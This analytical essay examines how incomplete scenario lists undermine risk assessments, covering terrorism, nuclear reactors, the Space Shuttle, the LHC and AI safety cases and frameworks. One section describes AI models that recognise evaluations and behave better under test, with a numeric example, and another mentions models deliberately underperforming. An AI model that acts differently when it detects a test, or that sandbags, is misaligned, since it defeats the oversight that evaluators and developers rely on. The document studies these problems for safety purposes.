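The example also assumes, though the premises don't say so, that the unlisted attack works more often than the listed ones. If posing as the contractor worked only 5% of the time, the assessment's 0.1 would still be right. Analysts probably list the most obvious attacks first, and these may include most of the best ones. If the unlisted attacks have success rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and so on, the council makes progress each time it finds and blocks one. If a hundred of them have a success rate of 0.4, it makes no progress until it has blocked them all. The argument's strength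 therefore depends on how quickly the attacker's options get worse, which can't be learned from the list.

### Probabilities that depend on the assessment

Brown and Cox (2011) wrote *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* in response to analysts who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of a terrorist attack and that of an accident or a natural disaster. They describe a defender whose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too difficult. He chooses the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because he has seen it. A less confident attacker might instead trust the experts and choose whichever attack they think most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would come true.

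Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

If the attacker simply chooses the better odds, he chooses B. Defending heavily against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves 480,000. But suppose he can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and he uses it. Otherwise he switches to A. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defences now saves

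0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender had both success rates right and still chose the worse defence, because she didn't consider what the attacker might learn.

Records of past attacks can mislead her in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent this history of successful attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
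| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row concludes that A is about four times as likely to succeed as B, and spends her budget on stopping A. The attackers switch to B, and both groups succeed nearly twice as often as they did with A. Brown and Cox argue that telling the defender's experts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless if the attackers know things the experts don't.

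These examples are strong evidence that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. They are much weaker evidence that lists omit good attacks, because the defender in each example has listed every possible attack. Brown and Cox mention options that "we have overlooked" only in passing. They recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss across all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows, which still requires a list of attacks. They also recommend spending on resilience (a system's ability to keep working or recover quickly after a disruption), which depends much less on such a list.

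### Better models of the attacker

In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council published a critique of the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk. The Department had used an event tree covering 28 biological agents. Experts supplied the probability of each choice a terrorist might make, and these probabilities didn't depend on how much harm the attack would do. The committee objected that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input", because terrorists constantly adjust their tactics to exploit weaknesses.

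The committee recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until the Department had corrected it. The committee objected to the way the assessment treated terrorists and had also found mathematical and statistical mistakes.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same report, describes three alternative models. In one of them, the defender invests in a set of defences d. The attacker observes them and chooses the attack a that will do the most damage. The defender then limits the damage with whatever response m the earlier investment allows. If D is the damage before the response and M is the amount the response prevents, the defender looks for

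min over d, max over a, min over m of D(d, a) − M(d, a, m)

This corrects the error of assuming that a terrorist, like the weather, doesn't respond to defenses, but the attack *a* still has to come from a list. If the planner applied the model to the sluice gate with her three listed attacks, she would get a best option of 0.1, exactly as before. The model can predict that a saboteur will switch from breaking the lock to bribing the keeper, but not that he will pose as the contractor, because that attack isn't on her list.

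The committee did suggest ways to find new threats. It called red teaming a relatively inexpensive way for decision makers to learn what they have overlooked, and pointed out that in TOPOFF 3, a very large American terrorism exercise, the defenders had responded to attacks scripted in advance. (Gerald Brown helped to develop the model with three stages, so the Council's critique and his paper with Cox are not independent of each other.)

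### What a quiet decade proves

Suppose ten years pass and nobody opens the town's sluice gate. This may only mean that nobody has tried. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation of this kind can establish that something is secure, because security concerns the future as well as the past. A single successful attack, however, can show that the town's defences are insufficient.

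Herley's main target, however, is the claim that a particular precaution is necessary. To refute the claim that secure passwords must be long, someone would have to produce a short password and show that it is secure, which nobody can do. Herley used a six-letter password at a major online retailer for 15 years without trouble, but this proves nothing either way. People therefore keep adding precautions when they think of new attacks, but no observation gives them a reason to remove one. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts who follows the advice to use a different password for each could have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 places of π.

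A list of attacks can grow in the same way, with people adding every attack they can imagine and never deleting any. The adversary argument has a related weakness, because the claim that "an attacker will eventually find something we missed" has no deadline. However long we wait without seeing such an attack, the claim could still be true. An auditor can make it testable by adding a budget and a time limit. For example, she could claim that four people with £20,000 and a month will find an unlisted way to open the gate, and then hire a red team to try.

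*Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories and suggests that they should develop through counterexamples, with each successful attack leading to a better claim. This approach works well for software that developers can repair after an attack, but poorly for catastrophes unless the counterexamples come from red teams or near misses.

### Attackers who copy and economise

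The saboteur in the example knows about the council's defences and every alternative. Real attackers often know much less and copy one another. In November 1971, a man hijacked an American airliner, collected a ransom and escaped by parachute. Several people tried the same thing the following year.

If only a quarter of saboteurs think of posing as the contractor and the rest try a listed attack, their average success rate is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175, which is closer to the assessment's 0.1 than to the argument's 0.4. For burglary or fraud, where there are many small attacks, the average is a reasonable guide to losses.

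One inventive attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 20 groups each have a 5% chance of thinking of the unlisted attack, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, and the others can then copy it.

Attackers also have limited money. Herley observes that adapting is seldom free, and the National Research Council points out that terrorists can't afford to develop attacks with every major pathogen. Suppose posing as the contractor would cost £50,000 in forged papers and equipment. A blackmailer who expects £100,000 from a successful attack would receive 0.4 × £100,000 = £40,000 on average, which is less than he would spend, so he has no reason to try. If he expected £200,000, he would receive £80,000 on average and might go ahead. Cost therefore protects the town better against criminals than against a government or a group that cares little about money.

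The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy organisation, criticised the Department's assessment for emphasising vulnerabilities while giving little consideration to what people know about adversaries' intentions and abilities. An assessor who ignores this knowledge may assume that somebody will carry out every possible attack.

Some attackers do adapt, though. American City & County's *Designing systems to guard against terrorism* summarises *Breaching the Fortress Wall*, a study by Jackson, Chalk and colleagues of how terrorist groups have responded to defensive technologies. The study also warns that terrorists could use the defences themselves, for example by setting off detectors to cause false alarms and chaos. A list that was complete when the defender wrote it can therefore go out of date. If the council puts an alarm on the sluice gate, it makes a new attack possible,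 because a saboteur can trigger the alarm every night until the keeper stops responding.

Imitation and cost make the unlisted attack less likely, which narrows the argument's conclusion but doesn't refute it. The assessment's figure is still 0.1 when a capable saboteur has an option at 0.4.

### Steps that every attack shares

A defender can sometimes stop an attack she hasn't thought of by guarding a step that it has in common with the attacks on her list. Whoever opens the sluice gate, the water takes several hours to reach the town. Suppose the council pays a warden to check the gate every hour, and the warden closes it in time in 70% of the cases where an attack would otherwise have flooded the town. This multiplies every success rate by 0.3:

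| Defences | Each listed attack | Unlisted attack | Saboteur's best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Against listed attacks only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Warden only | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The warden alone does more good than all three other defences, even though each of those cuts the attack it targets by more than 70%.

The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 shows how this might work. According to the National Research Council, terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. The bag passed through Frankfurt and was loaded onto the flight in London. Staff at both airports assumed that somebody had inspected it at the start of the journey, so they didn't inspect it themselves. An analyst studying flights from London could easily have left Malta off the list. If staff in London had inspected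 every bag before loading it, they could have caught the bomb even if nobody had considered Malta, provided their method could detect it.

But the claim that every attack passes through a certain step is also a claim of completeness. A saboteur who digs through the embankment never touches the gate, so the warden doesn't reduce his chance of success. The planner has replaced a long list of attacks with a short list of routes, which is easier to check but may still have gaps. The reply refutes the argument only where the step is unavoidable. Physics sometimes guarantees this. For example, nobody can flood the hospital without getting water into it.

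### Listing effects and limits

The planner can therefore start from the water in the hospital and ignore how it got there. If the council moves the generator and its fuel pump upstairs and practises evacuating the wards, patients will be safer whether a saboteur, a broken dam or groundwater causes the flood. The National Research Council makes a similar distinction between vaccines, which help only against biological attacks, and recovery plans and communication systems, which may reduce the harm from biological, chemical and radioactive attacks.

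This reply refutes the argument for any effect the hospital can withstand, because it no longer matters if the scenarios omit an attack that causes that effect. But the list of effects can still be incomplete. The hospital might be ready for half a metre of clean water but not for the same depth of water with chlorine in it.

Another approach is to list what the attacker can't do. Cryptographers may assume, for example, that no attacker has enough computing power to solve a certain problem, and prove that a cipher is secure if the assumption holds. The proof then covers methods nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within that limit.

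*Status Report on the First Round*, a review of candidates for a new American encryption standard, describes a cipher called DFC, which had a proof of this kind. The proof covered some forms of attack under a mathematical model. Other researchers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher with methods outside the model. Its designers acknowledged that such a proof is no cure-all outside its "domain of applicability", but maintained that it still added some security.

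Evidence from ordinary software is more encouraging. *The HACMS program* reports a test of compilers, programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. Random testing found 325 bugs across several compilers, including CompCert, which has been mathematically proved correct. CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof didn't cover and in the description of the hardware that the proof assumed. About six years of processor time revealed no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof did cover, although the tests found bugs in those stages of every other compiler. However, a capable attacker would look for weak assumptions, which random testing doesn't do.

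Limits on the attacker narrow the argument to the assumptions behind them. This is a real improvement if an auditor can check a handful of assumptions more thoroughly than she could search for every possible method. (A bound on the total harm would need no list of attacks at all.)

### Systems that can recognise a test

So far the opponent has been someone outside the system, but the system itself may also behave differently under test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution while it ran. Regulators had pollution on their list and tested for it, but the results didn't apply to cars on the road.

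In the sluice gate example, the assessment was right about the three listed attacks and wrong only about the one it omitted. If a system can recognise a test, the assessment may also be wrong about the listed scenarios. An auditor who finds that the list is complete has therefore not shown that the results are reliable.

This is a current concern for AI. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that advanced language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Some models have written in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test, and in some experiments models behaved better when they had written this. It's hard to tell how much this distorts any particular evaluation's results, because behaviour is hardest to measure in ordinary use.

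Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of ordinary uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, 1,000 tests will produce about two harmful responses instead of 20, and the developer will estimate a rate of 0.2%. If it recognises all of them, the developer will see no harmful responses, and another 100,000 tests of the same kind won't reveal any.

This can happen even if the model isn't planning anything. If a developer retrains a model each time it fails, until it passes every test, the final model may be safe in general or only in situations resembling the tests, and the test results would be the same either way.

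The replies based on imitation and cost are much weaker here. A saboteur has to spend money to find an unlisted attack, but a model that has learned to recognise tests can find one with almost no extra effort. Defences at a common step still help if they operate during ordinary use. If a person has to approve every payment a model makes, for instance, the protection depends on whether that person can spot a harmful payment, not on how the model behaved in the laboratory. The developer can test the approver directly by slipping harmful payments into the queue.

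## The argument from novel technologies

A saboteur can make a good list of scenarios go out of date. With a new technology, the list may be poor from the start, even if nobody intends any harm:

1. Analysts find scenarios from experience with a system, or from a model of the system that people have tested against reality.
2. A new technology has little experience behind it and no well-tested model.
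3. The list may therefore leave out a large share of the risk.
4. Nobody can measure that share in advance, because past accidents, checklists and other teams' lists all draw on the same limited experience.

Suppose the riverside town wants to replace its sluice gate with an inflatable barrier of a kind nobody has built. The engineers know how rubber cracks and pumps fail, so their list includes a split seam and a failed pump. They don't know what three winters of ice will do to wet, half-inflated fabric. If they calculate a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per year, that figure covers only the kinds of failure they thought of.

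The argument shows only that a low calculated risk is weak evidence that the barrier is safer than the gate. The barrier may well be safer. The argument also applies more to some machines than others, since most new machines consist largely of old parts. It is strongest where familiar parts combine in an unfamiliar way.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford described a similar problem for science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argues that history gives little reason to assume this. Nineteenth-century biologists, for example, settled on accounts of heredity without conceiving of alternatives that the evidence at the time also supported and that later biologists accepted. A risk analyst who declares a system safe after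 blocking every listed route to an accident similarly assumes that the list is complete.

The analyst's task is easier if she needs only decision completeness. Stanford's argument is also a problem for premise 4. He judges how often scientists miss alternatives from past theories. Similarly, if the record of earlier technologies shows that lists fall short, it should also show at least roughly how far.

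Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss how to reason about unknown possibilities in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). People can't list possibilities they are unaware of, but they seem to learn which situations tend to bring surprises. The planner can therefore reasonably expect more surprises from the inflatable barrier than from another steel gate.

Steele and Stefánsson also reject the simple rule of responding to a surprise by making room for the new possibility and keeping the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportions. Suppose the planner thinks river floods are three times as likely as floods from the drains, and then discovers a forgotten pipe that connects the river to the drains. She has to add a scenario and also raise the probability of drain floods relative to river floods. A missing scenario can therefore also make the probabilities of the listed scenarios wrong.

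### Three Mile Island

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had no meltdown of a commercial reactor to draw on. It used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of one at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others.

The NRC appointed seven people to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that it is "conceptually impossible" for such trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that the trees omitted only small contributions to the risk. They called a contribution significant if it at least doubled the overall risk. This standard is simpler to apply than decision completeness, but it does not account for how close the risk is to the legal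 limit.

The reviewers disagreed about whether the study met the standard. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that an unlisted accident would turn up. Others concluded that such accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor but not by ten. They pointed out that no newly identified accident sequence had doubled the risk estimate since 1975, and that several hundred reactor-years of operation should have begun to produce warning signs of any major accident the study had missed. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give that much confidence about such a complex system.

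The lack of meltdowns did almost nothing to settle this. Over 300 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none is 98.5% if the study's estimate is right and 86% if the true rate is ten times higher. Small failures are better evidence because they are much more common, but somebody has to recognise them as warning signs.

The review appeared in September 1978. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the system had too much water because their instruments were misleading. They cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants from the same manufacturer, which hadn't told its customers.

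People still disagree about whether this accident was on the list. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with "prophetically identifying key safety weaknesses" behind the accident. The study had found that small leaks, human errors and disturbances in normal operation were important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this finding.

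In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) count the accident as one the study missed. The study's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling left out the possibility that poor instruments might mislead the operators. So the list contained the leak and the loss of cooling, but not the reason the operators would turn the cooling down. The accident is some evidence for the novelty argument, but it is at least as good evidence that regulators can fail to act on scenarios they already have.

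Benjamin and colleagues also compare the study's estimate with later experience. They count three accidents with melted cores (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the estimate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000, or ten times the estimate.

Three accidents are too few to establish either ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the rate over all 15,000 reactor-years runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, so the study's estimate is just inside it. The study was also about American reactors, and Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different. On the other hand, counting reactors instead of accidents would raise the rate, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima.

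### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two flights killed their crews. Analysts estimated the risk repeatedly:

| Analysis | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| Wiggins, early in the programme | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax, early in the programme | 1 in 35 |
| Two later assessments of limited scope | 1 in 131 and 1 in 234 |
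| Later full assessments | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 |
| Hamlin and colleagues (2011), looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 |

Hamlin and colleagues took the Shuttle's final risk model, which included everything NASA had learned from both accidents, and applied it to the Shuttle as it was in 1981. If they are right, the Wiggins estimate was too low by a factor of 80 to 800, while Weatherwax's estimate, which relied on the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, was within a factor of three. A rough estimate based on similar machines can evidently be more accurate than a detailed analysis of a new one.

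The figure of 1 in 12 is also an estimate, and it may be too high. The Shuttle flew safely 24 times before Challenger broke apart in 1986. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on each of those flights, the chance that all 24 would be safe would have been only about 12%.

Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to estimate how much of the risk was "unknown or underappreciated". They removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents about booster failures and debris, and recalculated. Just before the Challenger flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found. By the 87th flight, it was about three times. Nobody had carried out those assessments, and analysts in the 1980s would probably have missed more of the risk, because the reconstruction includes decades of other lessons.

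The factor of five also combines two kinds of mistake, which are missing scenarios and underestimating known ones. Hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of Challenger's boosters, and a piece of insulating foam punctured Columbia's wing in 2003. Engineers had seen damaged seals and foam strikes on earlier flights but underestimated how dangerous they were. The factor therefore doesn't measure how much risk came from scenarios nobody had listed.

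### Adding a margin

If past lists of scenarios were incomplete, an analyst can increase the calculated risk to allow for missing scenarios. In NASA-funded work, Benjamin and colleagues suggest a multiplier based on past programmes. With a margin of m, the total risk is the calculated risk × (1 + m).

Researchers used the speed at which several rockets' failure rates fell to infer how much of the early risk was unknown or underappreciated. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers built in a great hurry, the initial risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times the known risk, and for Delta, the two were roughly equal. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable. This supports the novelty argument, since the design with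 the most experience behind it had the smallest share of unknown or underappreciated risk.

Suppose engineers calculate that a new spacecraft has a 1 in 500 chance of losing its crew, and NASA will accept 1 in 150. The conditions in this table are simplified:

| Conditions | Margin | Total risk | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the failure rate has levelled off | 0 | 1 in 500 | Yes |
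| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety first | 1 | 1 in 250 | Yes |
| New technology and time pressure, but safety first | 2 | 1 in 167 | Yes |
| New technology and time pressure, with cost or schedule as important as safety | 4 | 1 in 100 | No |
| The same under extreme time pressure, with safety a low priority | 9 | 1 in 50 | No |

This is much better than assuming the unlisted risk is zero. However, the ratios come mostly from a few rockets, and some early failures may have had causes that engineers knew about but were slow to fix. The table also cites Delta as the reason for a margin of 1, although Delta's own figures imply a margin of about zero.

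The multiplier can also make a poor search look safer. If a careless team finds only half the risk a careful team would find, it calculates 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 500. With a margin of 4, the total is 1 in 200, and the spacecraft passes. An auditor should therefore set a larger margin for a team that finds few of the seeded omissions.

#### Treating completeness as uncertain

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add a branch for unknown causes at each level of the fault tree, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. They estimate the probability of unknown causes by starting from a belief about the system's total risk. For example, launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a new one is unlikely to do better than one in 500, even if its fault tree implies a lower failure rate.

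Let K be the probability of failure from known causes, U the probability from unknown causes and T the total. If the two kinds of cause are independent, T = K + U − KU, so

U = (T − K) / (1 − K)

If the fault tree gives 0.1 and experience with similar systems suggests 0.3, then U = 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. Unknown causes are then more than twice as likely as known ones to destroy the system. Everett and Dezfuli get an average U of 0.23 when they treat both inputs as uncertain.

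The belief about the total risk, T, should also change once the analysis is finished. They define a completeness factor, K/T, where K is the risk that the analysis finds, and give it a range of possible values. If the most likely value is 0.3, a calculated risk of 0.1 suggests a total of about 0.33. They use Bayes' theorem to combine this with the original belief.

One advantage of this approach is that successful tests count as evidence that the list is complete. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the list is complete, in which case the system fails in 10% of tests, and a 50% chance that it covers only a third of the risk, in which case the system fails in 30%. The probability of five successes in a row is 59% in the first case and 17% in the second. After seeing five successes, she should put the chance that the list is complete at 78%.

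Everett and Dezfuli argue that requiring a belief about the total risk isn't much of a burden, because someone without one has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. But the town council has good reason to suspect that its engineers have missed something about the inflatable barrier, simply because the barrier is new, even though the council may have no idea whether the true risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. Everett and Dezfuli are right that most engineered systems evolve from earlier ones, and the method suits those systems, but it is much less useful for technology that really is new.

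### Bounding the risk without a list

In the years before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva in 2008, some people worried that its collisions might create something able to destroy the Earth, such as a microscopic black hole. Physicists could have listed every dangerous object the collider might produce and examined each one. Their main argument didn't need such a list:

1. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, produce collisions with at least as much energy as those in the LHC.
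2. They have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years.
3. The Earth and those other bodies still exist.
4. Collisions of this energy are therefore very unlikely to destroy a planet by any mechanism, including one nobody has thought of.

A safety review for CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, estimated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone. (The Earth's survival is slightly suspect as evidence, because nobody would be here to discuss it otherwise. That problem doesn't apply to other planets and stars.)

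But a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light, and a black hole could fly straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams collide head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. These stars have survived for a very long time, so such black holes either don't form or don't grow fast enough to matter.

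Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An argument may conclude that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, but the argument itself may be wrong. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster would have a probability of 1 in 10,000 if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 10 million to the probability of disaster. This is 100 times the probability estimated in the argument, so it accounts for nearly all of the risk.

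Physicists do make such mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a US hydrogen bomb released about as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT. Its designers had expected about 6 million, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

The objection shows that a reader shouldn't accept an extremely small probability just because the calculation produces one. It doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. If P(X given not A) is also one in a billion, the flaw makes no difference. Nobody can measure that probability or the chance of a flaw very well. A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The argument from dense stars closes a specific gap, but it relies on some of the same physics, so the two could fail together.

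### Arguments that an AI model lacks an ability

Some AI safety cases have a similar form. A developer writes a safety case to show, step by step and with evidence, why the risk of using a system for a given purpose is acceptable. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a certain kind of catastrophe requires an ability the model lacks. If both parts of the claim are true, no scenario of that kind can happen, whether or not anyone has listed it.

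The developer has to show that the ability is necessary. Suppose a developer argues that a model can't cause a major cyberattack because it can't discover new flaws in well-defended software. An attacker could still use the model to write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The developer's argument has the same gap as the claim that every saboteur has to open the sluice gate.

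An AI developer also has to show that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, and its evidence is much weaker than the physicists' evidence. Cosmic rays had already produced enormous numbers of collisions like the LHC's without causing a catastrophe. An AI developer usually has only the results of tests that it or its evaluators designed, and a model may fail a test because the testers prompted it in the wrong way. In 2022, researchers found that the same language models did much better at many mathematical problems when prompted to reason step by step. Unlike the laws of physics, a model's abilities can also change after the safety review, because users can connect it to new tools, or retrain it if they can obtain a copy.

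A developer can copy one strength of the collider argument by making the tests more demanding than ordinary use. Evaluators could have more time, better tools and more freedom to retrain the model than any expected user. If the model still can't do the task, the result also covers weaker attempts that nobody has imagined. This doesn't help if the model deliberately underperforms, or if the evaluators have underestimated the users.

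*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases from the perspective of safety engineering. It examines a template for a "cyber inability argument" published by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. Feakins and colleagues found that the template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly with evidence, and gives no argument for why the evidence justifies the claim. Such an argument is needed because tests could easily miss an unlisted kind of cyberattack, so their results alone don't justify a claim of no risk.

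They also complain more broadly that these safety cases treat a model as safe because the developer can't find problems with it at deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the case. This criticism is slightly unfair to a good inability test, in which evaluators try hard to make the model succeed. But design decisions could give a second reason to believe the result. If a developer had removed information about biological weapons from the training data, that would explain why the model failed to help build one. Feakins and colleagues caution that developers can't remove such information completely because the datasets are so large.

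Even a small chance of a mistake in the argument can account for most of the estimated risk, as it did with the collider. If an inability argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a model that has the ability has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 1 in 2,000. The developer can't justify a claim of one in a million until it has reduced one of those two figures.

### Enlarging use in stages

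The town could also try the inflatable barrier on a small stream, fix whatever goes wrong, and then move to a larger one. It would accept that its first list will be incomplete and rely on experience to improve it.

Learning from failures can work, as it has with rockets. Benjamin and colleagues found that a rocket's chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each cause once it had appeared. Even so, a rocket that starts with a 40% chance of failure and improves at this rate will lose about 12 of its first 40 flights.

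Near misses also provide evidence, and they do less harm than accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 NRC report that screened 19,400 event reports from American reactors between 1969 and 1979. Its analysts examined 529 events in detail, classified 169 as precursors to a possible severe accident, and judged 52 of those significant. Only one of the 52, Three Mile Island, was a meltdown. However, the analysts did this work after that accident, and earlier cases of stuck valves had been of little use as warnings because the manufacturer hadn't passed on the information.

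A change can also make an old system partly new again. In the late 1990s, after more than 80 Shuttle flights, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the Shuttle's insulating foam, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and according to the retrospective model, the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. After a change like this, engineers should go back to an earlier stage, at least for the parts affected.

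The size of each stage matters too. If the council uses the barrier 300 times without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below about 1% per use. Another 300 uses should then bring no more than about three failures on average, but 3,000 uses could bring 30. In general, the upper limit on the expected number of failures is the size of the next stage divided by the size of the last, times about three.

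This calculation also shows why stages don't work for an irreversible catastrophe. Three failures may be acceptable if each floods a field, but not if one could destroy the town. To keep the expected number of failures below 0.01, the council would have to make the next stage 300 times smaller than the last, so it could never expand.

Introducing a technology in stages also fails if the small version can't show what the large one will do. A barrier tested on a stream, for example, won't be exposed to the ice on a river. Harm may also appear too late. Companies had sold the refrigerants called CFCs for more than 40 years before chemists warned in 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer. And some technologies can't be kept to a small first stage, because a developer can't recall a living organism that has begun to spread or an AI model that thousands of people have copied. For these, the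 developer needs a convincing upper bound on the harm before the first release.

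## How AI developers now identify and check their scenarios

Developers of the most capable AI models publish documents called safety frameworks. A typical framework names a few categories of catastrophic risk. For each category, it sets a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous and describes the precautions the developer will then take. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a British research organisation, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that regulation in California, New York and the EU builds on them.

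The frameworks are the industry's closest equivalent to published scenario sets, but most of their entries are categories such as "cyberattacks", which is about as specific as "flooding" would be in the riverside town's plan.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm to the public). Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how they should look for these risks.

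The developer first lists the risks its model could pose, starting from types given in an appendix. It has to consider serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information the EU's AI Office has given it. It then analyses the nature and source of each risk and decides which are systemic. It must treat four risks as systemic whatever the analysis finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI itself.

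For each risk on the list, the developer writes scenarios that are "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. It then gathers information from sources such as incident databases and forecasts, tests the model, and works out how the risk could lead to harm. Finally, it estimates the risk and keeps monitoring it after release.

Developers must show coverage only for the four compulsory risks, because only those risks form a fixed reference set. One scenario for each risk would be enough to cover the whole set. The other duties concern the process, and a developer can follow a process carefully and still miss something.

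The AI Office could read "appropriate" more strictly. Under the Code, one purpose of identifying risks is to help the developer decide whether they are acceptable. On the stricter reading, a set of scenarios is inappropriate if a missing one could reverse that decision, which is the test of decision completeness. But the Code doesn't explain how a developer would show that no missing scenario could reverse it. The Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what that is.

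A developer that finds a risk unacceptable has to add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the developer repeats this until the risk is acceptable "across all identified risks". A risk that nobody has identified therefore can't delay a release.

The Code makes developers learn from one another's incidents. A developer must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if an incident or near miss suggests that one of its models poses an unacceptable risk. The incident can involve a similar model from another company. This rule should prevent a repeat of the failure to share warnings about stuck valves before Three Mile Island, but it helps only after a first incident has happened.

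### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to disclose how they address severe harms, such as AI-assisted development of biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents.

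Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but it may also lead them to promise less. For example, a developer could be fined for skipping a yearly search for unknown risks only if its framework had committed to one. Under the law as signed, developers must describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire an auditor.

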